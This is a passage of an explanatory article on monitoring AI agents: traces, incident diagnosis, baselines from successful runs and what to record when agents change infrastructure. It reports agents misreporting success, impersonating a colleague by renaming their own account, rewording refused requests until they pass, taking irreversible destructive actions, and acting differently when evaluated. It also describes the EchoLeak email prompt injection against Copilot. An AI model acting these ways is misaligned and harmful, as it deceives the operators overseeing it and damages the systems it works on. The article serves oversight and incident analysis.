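# Monitoring what AI agents do: diagnosing incidents and learning from successful runs

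## What it means to monitor an AI agent

Monitoring an AI agent means recording what it does as it works and using those records to notice trouble, explain failures and repeat successes. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result, until the model marks the task as done or something else stops it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that nobody knows in advance how many of these rounds a task will take or what they will cost. An agent can edit code, change a database or reconfigure a cloud server without a person approving each step, so the record is often the only account of what happened.

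Much of the vocabulary of monitoring comes from operators who monitored software long before agents existed, but the methods for AI systems are newer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on 87 papers and three workshops. It found that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are still at an early stage.

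### One run, step by step

Suppose a company has a web shop at shop.example.com. Browsers trust the site because it presents a certificate, a small file that proves its identity and stops being valid on a fixed date. Six days before that date, someone tells an agent to renew it. One attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop, is a *run*. This invented one took 42 seconds:

```
start     length  step                                        result
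09:00:00  42.1 s  invoke_agent certificate-agent              finished
09:00:03   0.2 s    1 execute_tool  read servers.txt          OK: web-1
09:00:07   0.6 s    2 execute_tool  read site's expiry date   OK: 6 days left
09:00:12  14.8 s    3 execute_tool  request new certificate   OK: valid 90 days
09:00:31   0.9 s    4 execute_tool  copy it to web-1          OK
09:00:35   1.1 s    5 execute_tool  reload web-1              OK
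09:00:39   0.7 s    6 execute_tool  read site's expiry date   OK: 90 days left
```

The printout is a *trace*, the ordered record of one run. Each line is a *span*, one step with a start time, an end time and a parent step. The top line covers the whole run and is the parent of the six lines below it. Each of those six is a *tool call*, a request by the agent to a program outside the model, such as a shell command. The labels `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool` come from *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records.

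A full trace would also include a `chat` span for every call to the model. The printout omits these spans, which account for the time between tool calls. Tools ran for about 18 of the 42 seconds, and the model was producing text for the other 24. Some of that text is *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Before step 4, for example, the model might have written that one copy is enough because the list names one server.

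A model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, the *scaffold*, builds its prompt, runs the command the model writes and puts the result into the next prompt. Names differ between companies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, uses "trial" for a run, "transcript" or "trajectory" for a trace and "harness" for a scaffold.

Two more terms come from ordinary software. A *log* is a series of timestamped messages from a program, which need not be tied to a particular request. For example, the server web-1 would write a message at 09:00:35 saying it had reloaded, without mentioning an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* warns that such messages usually lack context and are far more useful when linked to a span. A *metric* is a number aggregated over many steps or runs, such as tool errors per hour. The certificate run had no tool errors, so it added nothing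 to that count.

But the run failed. The shop has two web servers, and servers.txt predates the second one, web-2, which still has the old certificate. The check in step 6 missed this because it happened to reach web-1. Six days later, every visitor sent to web-2 gets a security warning.

### Why ordinary service monitoring misses such a failure

A conventional dashboard would have shown nothing wrong on the morning of the run. It tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many errors it returns, and the shop was up, fast and free of errors. In August 2026 CNCF, the foundation behind much of the open-source software that runs cloud services, published a practitioner's account of several months with agents in production. The questions that mattered there were different: why one task cost far more than usual, why the agent called the same tool repeatedly, and whether it did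 what it said it did. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended.

Ordinary software has this gap too. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. The gap is much wider for agents because of how they choose actions, what their tools return and whose authority they act under.

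Conventional programs mostly take the same path when they get the same request, but agents often take different ones. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking things up in several documents. The average number of distinct action sequences per ten runs of a question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

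*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which parts of agents' behaviour vary between runs. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools such as contacts, calendars and email. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided the count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical lists score 1, and the average was 0.87. The arguments, the details passed to each tool, overlapped less, at 0.69 out of 1. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

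Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and both allowed a fair amount of randomness in the models' choice of words, so the exact figures will have changed, but the practical consequence is probably the same. Engineers usually start debugging by repeating the request that failed, but Steinder and Franke note that an agent may take a different path the second time and never show the fault. If nobody recorded the original run, engineers may have nothing left to examine.

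Variation between runs can help identify mistakes, but an alarm that goes off only when a run departs from the usual path would miss mistakes the agent makes every time. In Yagubyan's data, 90.2% of runs were correct where the order of tools was stable, compared with 61.2% where it varied. Variation in the arguments had no detectable relation to success. Mehta also found that agents were right more often when they were consistent, but this was partly because they were both less consistent and less often right on hard questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the relation disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Depending on the model, the agent was consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. The same would happen with the certificate agent, since every run that trusts servers.txt will take much the same path to the same mistake.

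Success codes are the next weak point. A program returns one, usually 200 on the web, when it has carried out a request without error, whether or not the request was a good idea. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one, but every tool call may still return a success code. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace shows a normal path from receipt to payment, with all spans completed.

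Steinder and Franke write that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence." They add that an error may surface long after it occurs, as when an outdated item in an agent's memory at step 3 causes a visible failure at step 18. Operators also can't rely on the agent's own account, because models are poor at detecting their own errors and some have fabricated reports of success under pressure.

Many security tools look for intruders, but an agent works with an account or key that its operator gave it. When the certificate agent copied a file to web-1, the server received an ordinary request made with the company's own deployment key. Operators usually fix permissions in advance, while the agent decides as it goes which calls to make. Steinder and Franke imagine an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission to delete records in bulk. The account has the right to delete, so no access check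 fails. Wang and colleagues count the misuse of delegated credentials among the security failures of agents, and stress that the cause may lie outside the agent, since hostile text in a tool's output can steer it. Watching the operating system more closely does not solve this. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on recording agents from outside their own software, notes that system-level monitoring can track every file access without capturing the reason for any of them, which makes it hard to tell a harmless operation from a catastrophic one.

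### Three uses of the same records

In *alerting*, a program watches the steps of a run as they happen and notifies a person if something looks wrong. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* that this can only catch problems that are recognisable at the time, such as the breach of a clear rule, a leak of sensitive data or an anomaly in activity. Alerting does not require storing the records afterwards, which matters to customers who want no logs kept. The CNCF account recommends alerting on metrics, above all on cost, with an alarm when a run costs several times that agent's recent average. The certificate run would not have set off such an alarm, because it was short and cheap. It also never made the same call twice in a row, as an agent stuck in a loop usually does.

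*Diagnosis* comes after the run. On the sixth day, an engineer opens the trace and works backwards from the security warning to step 4, where the agent copied the certificate to a single server, then to step 1, where it read a list with only one name on it. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying the step that caused a run to fail and, where several agents worked together, the agent responsible. The engineer can do this here because the trace includes the content of the step 1 result. If it had recorded only "OK", the engineer would have had to guess why the agent copied the certificate to just one server.

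A small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the timing matters. They built 32 tasks, such as updating the right one of two orders, ran each three times and planted a faulty decision in 72 of the 96 resulting samples. Some wrong actions left a permanent mark. When the agent could repair its work only after the run had failed, the final state was correct in 99% of the samples, up from 25%, but the share that avoided an unsafe operation stayed at 50%. When a detector interrupted the run at the first clear anomaly, that share rose to 87.5%. Telling the agent which step had caused the trouble rescued two more samples, too few to be statistically significant, and shortened the recovery by a little over one step. The detector found all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean samples, but we should expect much worse results on a live system, where researchers don't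 choose the faults.

*Learning across runs* requires comparing many traces. Suppose the company has traces of forty certificate renewals. In some, the agent read servers.txt; in others, it queried the load balancer, the machine that distributes visitors, for the servers it feeds, and those runs covered every server. The operator can now add that query to the instructions. Failed runs alone would not have justified the change, because they cannot show whether the successful runs also relied on the file. The operator needs a *baseline*, meaning how often something happens across all comparable runs, including successful ones.

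People cannot read all those traces. In the system that CNCF describes, a program checks every finished run for duration, cost, number of tool calls and loops, and passes the unusual ones to a person. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it means that nobody looks at the ordinary successes, so an operator who wants to learn from them has to sample them deliberately. Stored records can also help improve the alerts. Chan and colleagues expect log analysis to reveal new kinds of behaviour that should be monitored in real time.

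### Scoring and blocking

Monitoring is easy to confuse with testing, partly because both rely on traces. A test gives the agent a task with known success criteria and scores the result. Anthropic distinguishes the agent's final message from the outcome, which is the real state of the world. An agent may say it has booked a flight, for example, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The company advises testers that they should usually grade what the agent produced and not the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Yagubyan recommends nearly the reverse, tests that check the tool calls. Both agree that testers should not rely on the agent's final message. Their disagreement hardly matters for diagnosis, because the engineer needs to see the steps. A grader that checked both web servers would have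 marked the certificate run as a failure, and one that connected to the site once might have marked it as a success, but neither score would have led an engineer to servers.txt.

Live tasks also have no known correct answers to check an agent's work against, which Anthropic acknowledges as a weakness of production monitoring. Testing before release still cannot replace monitoring. Rao and colleagues point out that tests mostly take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

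Blocking changes what the agent does, whereas an alert only informs someone. The operators in the CNCF account set hard caps on the number of rounds, give each tool a call budget and refuse consecutive identical calls, because a tight loop can use up a budget in seconds, before any alert goes out. Chan and colleagues use "real-time monitoring" for both flagging and filtering. The distinction is still useful because the agent reads a refusal and chooses its next action based on it, so the trace should include refused calls like any other step.

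### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well monitoring works, each with different weaknesses. A theoretical argument can show that a certain record cannot settle a certain question, but not how often the question comes up. An engineering design such as *AgentSight* can show that a kind of record can be captured, but not that the record helps anyone find a cause. Controlled experiments can test that, because the researchers planted or labelled the fault and can mark a diagnosis right or wrong, though the tasks are usually smaller and tidier than live work. Measurements of agents in use supply real frequencies, often without a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded. Incident reports describe real damage and the steps that led to it. They are little help in estimating how common such damage is, because people do not write reports on uneventful runs, and the organisation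 that writes one is often a party to what went wrong.

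## Why a diagnosis needs what, when and how often

The trace of the certificate run fits at least three explanations of why web-2 kept its old certificate: servers.txt was out of date, the agent saw one name in it and concluded that there was one server, and whoever wrote the agent's instructions never told it to query the load balancer. All three are true, and each suggests a different repair. To decide which repair is worth making, an engineer needs to know what the agent read and did, in what order, and how often the same things happen in runs that turn out well.

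### What the agent read and did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches the possible causes of an incident to the records that could confirm or exclude them. It describes a chain of three kinds of cause, based on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from one person's slip back to the way the organisation works.

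*System factors* are properties that an agent keeps from one use to the next. Ezell and colleagues list four: the data and feedback used in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every use) and the scaffold. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations. Causes in training are harder to identify. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

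*Contextual factors* come from the particular task and its surroundings. The task may be vague, conflict with other instructions or come with too little time or money. A tool may be unavailable, broken, open to attack or more powerful than the task requires, or it may not report its errors to the agent. Information may be missing, outdated or misleading, or an attacker may have planted it. For instance, a customer service agent that usually looks up a person's past orders may give generic advice instead when the order system limits its requests.

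*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handles its inputs, and they come last in the chain, closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four types, which they illustrate with a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

- **Observation.** The agent overlooks an input. It misses a payment address that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
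- **Understanding.** It sees the input but misjudges what it means. It does not realise that subscriptions need code to bill customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making.** It chooses badly between options. It builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one is safer.
- **Action execution.** It carries out its choice badly, for example by leaving out the code that handles errors.

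"Cognitive" refers only to flaws that show in the agent's output and behaviour. The term does not imply that a model thinks as a person does.

In the certificate run, the outdated file is a contextual factor, the conclusion that one name meant one server is a cognitive error of understanding, and the gap in the instructions is a system factor if those instructions were in the system prompt. In this framework, cognitive errors arise from the other two kinds of cause, so an engineer who stops at "the agent misunderstood the file" has not found anything to fix. The categories sometimes overlap, as when a badly specified reward in training is both part of the system and a badly defined task. Ezell and colleagues advise filing such a cause under whichever category suggests a useful fix.

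They then mark which records can help test for each kind of cause. In this condensed version of their table, an asterisk means the record is mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | | |
| User's prompts | | yes | |
| External information, such as web pages | | yes | |
| Logs of the scaffold's components | yes | | |
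| Chain of thought | yes | yes | yes |
| Model's responses and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Timestamps, identifiers, location | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation and change logs | yes | | |
| System artifacts, such as the scaffold's code | yes | | |
| Settings, such as model version and random seed* | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to the model and system* | yes | yes | yes |
| Tools: version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state, errors | | yes | |

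The table is a rough guide. It does not list the user's prompt as evidence of cognitive errors, yet an investigator needs the prompt to show that an agent misread it. It also marks the chain of thought "yes" in every column, although Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

People can blame the wrong component when they diagnose a failure without the scaffold's logs, which are easy to leave out. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found an example in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs in which people had labelled the agent and step responsible. In 58 of the runs, an "orchestrator" agent directed several others. A text search showed that 26 of these ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator. In 25 of the 26, the scaffold then printed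 a final answer that no agent had written. The labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Some of the blamed agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but none produced the answer that was counted as wrong.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information is enough for a rough diagnosis. The system factor was that the scaffold caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was that Copilot could read the inbox containing the attacker's text. But public information doesn't show which of two possible cognitive errors occurred. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's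 own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the chain of thought. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences and the later patch to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the cause.

So investigators can use the framework to generate explanations and identify which records would decide between them. But one case without those records cannot show whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion. Public incident databases are unlikely to supply better test cases, since they depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. Without those details,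 a database could list both crashes under the same harm and technical cause.

Chan and colleagues had already made a broader case for activity logs in 2024. Logs let investigators trace harm to its source and connect an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running the agent and the provider of each tool could keep logs, because the company can see how a tool's output changed what the agent did next, while the provider can see what the agent did to the tool. Combined logs could also show how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another.

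The main objection to logging everything is privacy. If agents take over many of a person's activities, the agents' logs will record much of what that person does. Chan and colleagues therefore want more detailed logs for riskier activities, and want each investigator to see only what the investigation requires. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, while developers keep the complete logs for a set period and share them with investigators on request.

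### When each thing happened

A cause has to come before its effect, so the order of events rules out some explanations. The reload of web-1 at step 5 cannot explain why the agent copied the certificate to only one server at step 4. With clock times, the engineer can apply the same reasoning across systems. If web-2 had begun to show security warnings at 08:50, ten minutes before the run started, the engineer would have to look for another cause. This only works if the machines' clocks differ by less than the time between the two events.

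Knowing the order of the steps doesn't rule out any step before the failure. To narrow the choice, the engineer also needs to know which steps used the results of which others. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing these dependencies, gives an example from Who&When. At step 12, one agent looks up a table of film rankings. At step 16, a second agent uses that table to compare two rankings, and at step 19 the run gives a wrong count based on the comparison. The count depends on steps as far back as step 12, but both the method and the human label place the error in the comparison at step 16. The decisive error is therefore not always at the first or last step of a chain. *FALAT* (2026), a related method, warns that AI models asked to judge a trace often mistake an error passed on from an earlier step for the decisive one.

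Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which the damage took a long time to show. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. An engineer who saw only the last 80 turns would miss the renaming and might blame the colleague for not replying.

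Long delays between an error and its visible symptoms were common in a study of 95 failed runs from two public collections. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. The median delay before it surfaced was 5.5 steps, the average was 17.9, and the longest was 126. In 37 runs the error entered before the step that people had labelled as decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. An AI model located the errors by reading the traces, and nobody checked a sample of its answers by hand. Its choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs, which is some reassurance, although the model and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions. The exact medians are uncertain, but the general pattern of early errors and late symptoms is probably real.

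An engineer who doesn't know the order of an agent's mistakes may also fix the wrong kind. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had AI judges classify 6,967 mistakes in 1,122 runs. Faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Someone who counted mistakes without regard to order would conclude that the agents mainly needed help using their tools, although more runs first went wrong in reasoning or planning.

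They also found that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. The traces contain many cases where one error caused the next. But hard tasks produce more errors at every step, so some clustering would appear even if no error ever led to another.

Early errors are also the hardest to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), a program that diagnoses failed runs of coding agents, picked the right step in 19% to 26% of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, and in 54% to 57% when it was in the middle, depending on the model it used. When it was wrong, it chose too late a step 81% of the time, by 14.5 steps on average. A plan can be wrong long before any command or file shows it, and when an agent is wrong from the start, there is no earlier correct behaviour to compare with.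 This is a strong reason not to keep only the last part of a trace.

Some effects appear only after the run has ended, as the certificate warning did. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Its logs might have to outlast the agent, and investigators might have to combine them with the logs of a successor that took over its memory. Any bias in its hiring would be hard to see in a single decision, even with a complete record, but would show up when someone counted the outcomes of many decisions.

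### How often it happens in other runs

Suppose that an operator has 1,000 comparable runs, of which 100 failed. Two things stand out in the failed traces. In many of them the agent made the same call twice with identical arguments, and in nearly all of them it read a certain configuration file. The operator counts both in all 1,000 runs:

| | Failed runs | Successful runs | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
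| Repeated an identical call | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Did not repeat one | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Read the configuration file | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Did not read it | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Runs with a repeated call failed about eight and a half times as often as runs without one. The failure rate was 10% whether or not the agent read the file. But an engineer who had only the 100 failed traces would have seen the file in 95 of them and the repeated call in 60, and would probably have investigated the file first.

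The method is older than AI agents. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) traces it to statistical debugging, in which engineers record simple facts about many runs of a program and look for the ones that correlate with failure. The tool Tarantula, for example, scored each statement in a program by how often the program failed when that statement ran. *Insights Generator* (2026) includes a version for agents. It ranks tool calls, error messages and phrases by how much more often they occur in failing traces than in passing ones.

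Testing many such features will turn up some that correlate with failure by chance. Another method in the same paper tests 40 to 60 features for each set of tasks. If none of 60 features were related to failure, about three would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, so the method applies a stricter threshold. Small samples also make failure rates imprecise. A 40% failure rate measured over 150 runs with a repeated call is accurate to within about eight percentage points, but if the same rate comes from only 15 such runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%.

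Diagnoses by AI judges need a baseline just as much. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to mark the first mistake in failed runs of a coding agent, and included ten successful runs without telling them. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each found a mistake in eight of the ten, while two annotators working from the same rules, one human and one AI, flagged at most one. With successful runs from a weaker coding agent, the two judges found a mistake in all ten. Successful runs do contain missteps that the agent recovers from, so some of the steps the judges marked may have been real mistakes. But if a judge finds a mistake in most successful runs, the mistake it finds in a failed run is very weak evidence of why that run failed.

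A prominent result from Wang, Wen and colleagues has the same weakness. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure, but the agent acted on that evidence in only seven. This is a good reason to have a second model read the trace. However, the study included no successful runs, so it does not show whether agents ignore such evidence more often when they fail than when they succeed.

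Storing every successful trace is expensive, but a random sample is enough if the operator records the sampling rate and any changes to it, so that the counts can be corrected later. Suppose the operator keeps all 100 failures and a random tenth of the 900 successes. The stored traces now include 60 failures and 9 successes with a repeated call, so the failure rate appears to be 87% for runs with a repeated call and 33% for runs without one. Counting each stored success ten times gives the true rates of 40% and 4.7%.

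Sampling is less suitable for rare events. If something happens on average once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 runs has only a 63% chance of including it, because the chance that it is absent from all of them is 0.999^1000, or 37%. A sample of 100 runs has about a 10% chance, and reaching 95% takes nearly 3,000 runs.

The reverse question is what an operator can conclude from never having seen something. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this for surgeons who reported operations without any complications. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no complications in *n* patients. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives a *p* of very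 nearly 3/*n*.

An agent that never deleted the wrong file in 40 renewals could thus still do so in up to 7.5% of runs. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. At that rate, a company that runs its agent 10,000 times a month could still expect 30 wrong deletions a month. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the same system. If all the clean runs took place on a quiet test server, or if the operator has since changed the model, the count is much weaker evidence about the next run.

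### Why successes belong in the record

Drawing conclusions about all runs from only the failed ones is *selection bias*, in which the choice of cases distorts the conclusions. In his 2018 slides *Implementing resilient health care*, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel illustrates this with a borrowed analogy, asking whether anyone can understand a happy marriage by studying only divorces. Studying only successes can mislead too. An operator who had only the 900 successful traces would find a repeated call in one of every ten and might think it harmless.

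Hollnagel has built a wider theory on this point, called Safety-II. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation, sets it out for aviation. Conventional safety work, or Safety-I, looks for whatever malfunctioned and tries to remove it. If one event in 10,000 goes wrong, hardly anyone studies the 9,999 that go right. According to the white paper, successes and failures have the same source. Procedures never cover every situation, so people constantly adjust their work to the conditions, and the adjustments that usually make things go right occasionally make them go wrong. An investigator should therefore begin with how the work normally succeeds, because whatever failed this time has almost certainly gone right many times before.

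The certificate agent fits this description. Relying on servers.txt worked at every renewal while the shop had a single server. The agent did nothing unusual on the day it failed.

Safety engineers have strongly criticized the theory. Nancy Leveson, who has worked in the field for 40 years and contributed to the report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, calls it "a giant step backward" in *Safety III* (2020). She denies that engineers practise anything like Safety-I, and objects that Hollnagel never defines what it means for something to "go right". For example, a flight can arrive on time and please its passengers without being any safer. She also argues that engineers learn almost everything from failure, and that success makes them overconfident. If her husband always fills the tank of their car, she learns not to check the fuel gauge, and one day she is stranded. Investigators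 also cannot rely on studying frequent small problems, because rare disasters in complex systems often have different causes.

Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, adds that the school of thought behind Safety-II accepts working as close as possible to the boundary of failure. He sets this against defence in depth, the principle of placing several barriers between an error and a disaster. The same worry applies to agents, because an operator who copies whatever successful runs have in common may copy a shortcut, such as skipping a final check, that has saved time so far only because there were no errors to catch.

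Leveson is right about overconfidence, and the certificate agent illustrates her argument as well as it does Hollnagel's. But one of her main reasons for ignoring normal work does not apply to agents. She sees no point in investigating why brakes usually stop a car, because engineers designed them to do so and already know why. Nobody designed the particular path an agent takes through a task, and Mehta and Yagubyan found that it can differ from one run to the next, so the operator has to learn the usual path from records. Investigators also need to know what was usual to answer Leveson's own question of why behaviour departed this time from what was usual and safe.

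Her complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Before comparing successes with failures, an operator has to decide which runs succeeded, and for six days the certificate run would have counted as a success. Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 runs that passed their tests even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. Such runs make the comparison less clear because the behaviour the operator is looking for is counted among the successes. Operators need to revise the labels when they discover damage later, which they can do only if the trace still exists.

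### From association to cause

Even a perfect count shows only that two things occur together. In the example, the repeated call may have caused the failures, for instance by making a payment twice. It may also have been a reaction to something else that caused them. Suppose that a server the agents depended on was timing out during 200 of the 1,000 runs, and that all 100 failures were among those 200:

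| | Runs | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server timing out, call repeated | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Server timing out, call not repeated | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Server working, call repeated | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Server working, call not repeated | 770 | 0 | 0% |

These are the same runs as before, and the totals still give 40% and 4.7%. But among runs where the server was in the same state, those that repeated the call failed no more often than those that didn't. Agents repeated calls because the server did not answer, and runs failed for the same reason. A rule against repeated calls would therefore not have prevented any failures. The operator can discover this only if someone recorded the timeouts, so an incomplete record of what happened can lead to a wrong conclusion from how often it happened. Even with the timeouts recorded, there may be another such factor that nobody thought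 to record.

The solution is to change something and see whether the result changes. One option is to restart the agent many times from a point within a failed run and measure how often it succeeds. Shen and colleagues did this and found no drop in the chance of success at about two thirds of the steps that AI judges had blamed. A later section describes these replay experiments.

The operator could instead block repeated calls in a randomly chosen half of new runs. Choosing at random spreads the timeouts and any other unrecorded factors about evenly over both halves. If repeated calls caused the extra failures, blocking them should lower the failure rate from 10% to about 4.7%, and roughly 380 runs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. If the server caused the extra failures, both halves should fail about equally often. Blocking could also raise the failure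 rate, since agents sometimes recover by trying again, and 90 of the runs with a repeated call had succeeded.

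## What to record when an agent works on software infrastructure

Operators have to choose what to record before they know what will go wrong, because events such as server timeouts can't be added to the log later if they weren't recorded as they happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, makes the same point about stored data. If the software did not record where an item came from and how to restore it, an investigator can inspect only its current value, and a rollback will fail.

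The choice of what to record matters more when an agent works on software infrastructure (servers, databases, networks and their settings), because its changes usually remain after the run ends. A command that is harmless on a test server can also be disastrous on the live one.

### Signals for each action

| Signal | Question it answers | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the run, and on whose authority | Who asked for this, and could that person have done it directly? | An agent does something its user had no right to do |
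| Versions of the model, prompt, scaffold and tools | Did the agent's software change before the trouble began? | A new tool version breaks a task that used to work |
| Each tool call, with arguments and result | What did the agent do, and what came back? | The agent uses the right tool with the wrong server name |
| Text the model wrote before the call | What reason did the model give? | A sensible action rests on a false assumption |
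| Credential and permission used | What made the action possible? | A test task runs with a production key |
| Approvals, refusals and human interruptions | Did anyone agree to this exact action? | The agent rewords a refused request until it passes |
| Target resource and environment | Which system changed, and was it test or production? | The agent makes the right change to the wrong system |
| State before and after, and whether anyone can undo the change | What did the action alter, and how can someone restore it? | The agent overwrites a setting that nobody remembers |
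| Start time, duration and order | What came first, and what was slow? | The agent deletes the old copy before the new one is ready |
| Outcome, including later reversal | Did the result last? | A change counts as a success until an engineer reverses it the next day |

AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, recommends recording most of these from the first day. Its list includes the environment, the approval status and a flag for actions with side effects, but not the credential or the previous state.

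The account that made a call rarely identifies the person who initiated it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that can run from a user through an agent, an add-on skill and a tool to an outside service. A log of only the last link shows which component acted, but not who started the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain as it stood at the time of each call, which is sensible because permissions may change before anyone investigates.

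Recording refusals is as important as recording approvals. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval for the second version. A log of only completed actions would show one ordinary email, so an investigator could not tell whether the agent had followed the policy or found a way around it.

A missing field can make such a question unanswerable however many events the log contains. Suppose a company requires approval before any change to production. Nian and colleagues show that if the log has no field for approvals, it is "undecidable" whether the agent complied. This follows almost by definition, but it gives operators a useful test. They can list the rules they expect to check and see whether the log has every field that each rule mentions.

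Recording the scaffold's version as well as the model's name helps explain changes in cost, not only failures. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the cost of completing one software feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds, even though the model, the feature and the required review were the same. An operator who records only the model's name could mistake a cost change caused by a scaffold update for a fault.

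Two steps can have the same timestamp, so clock times alone may not show which came first. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) therefore calls for recording both the time and a sequence number that only increases.

Recording the system's state before an agent acts lets someone repair any damage, provided the action can be reversed. In the repair experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues, monitoring included snapshots of the system's state. The remaining failures were those where the agent did something irreversible before the next check. An operator can restore a database setting from a snapshot but can't use one to recall an email, so the record should also show whether the action was reversible.

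### A change to the wrong environment

Suppose the web shop has two copies of its systems: production, which customers use, and staging, which developers use for tests. Each has a database called orders-db. A developer asks an agent to limit the staging database to 20 simultaneous connections for a test. The agent works in a command window where someone logged in to production that morning, so its command limits the production database instead. At noon, when the shop gets busy, many customers cannot check out.

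A basic log of the run looks like this:

```
11:40:02  set_config  orders-db max_connections=20    OK
11:40:09  get_config  orders-db max_connections       OK: 20
```

The agent even checked its work, but the check went to the same wrong database. A fuller record of the first call would be:

```
time         11:40:02
call         set_config orders-db max_connections=20
result       OK
environment  production
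credential   prod-admin, from a login at 09:15
before       max_connections=400
after        max_connections=20
undo         set_config orders-db max_connections=400
```

Each added field allows another conclusion:

| The record contains | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Call and result only | The agent set a limit of 20 on a database called orders-db, in one environment or the other. |
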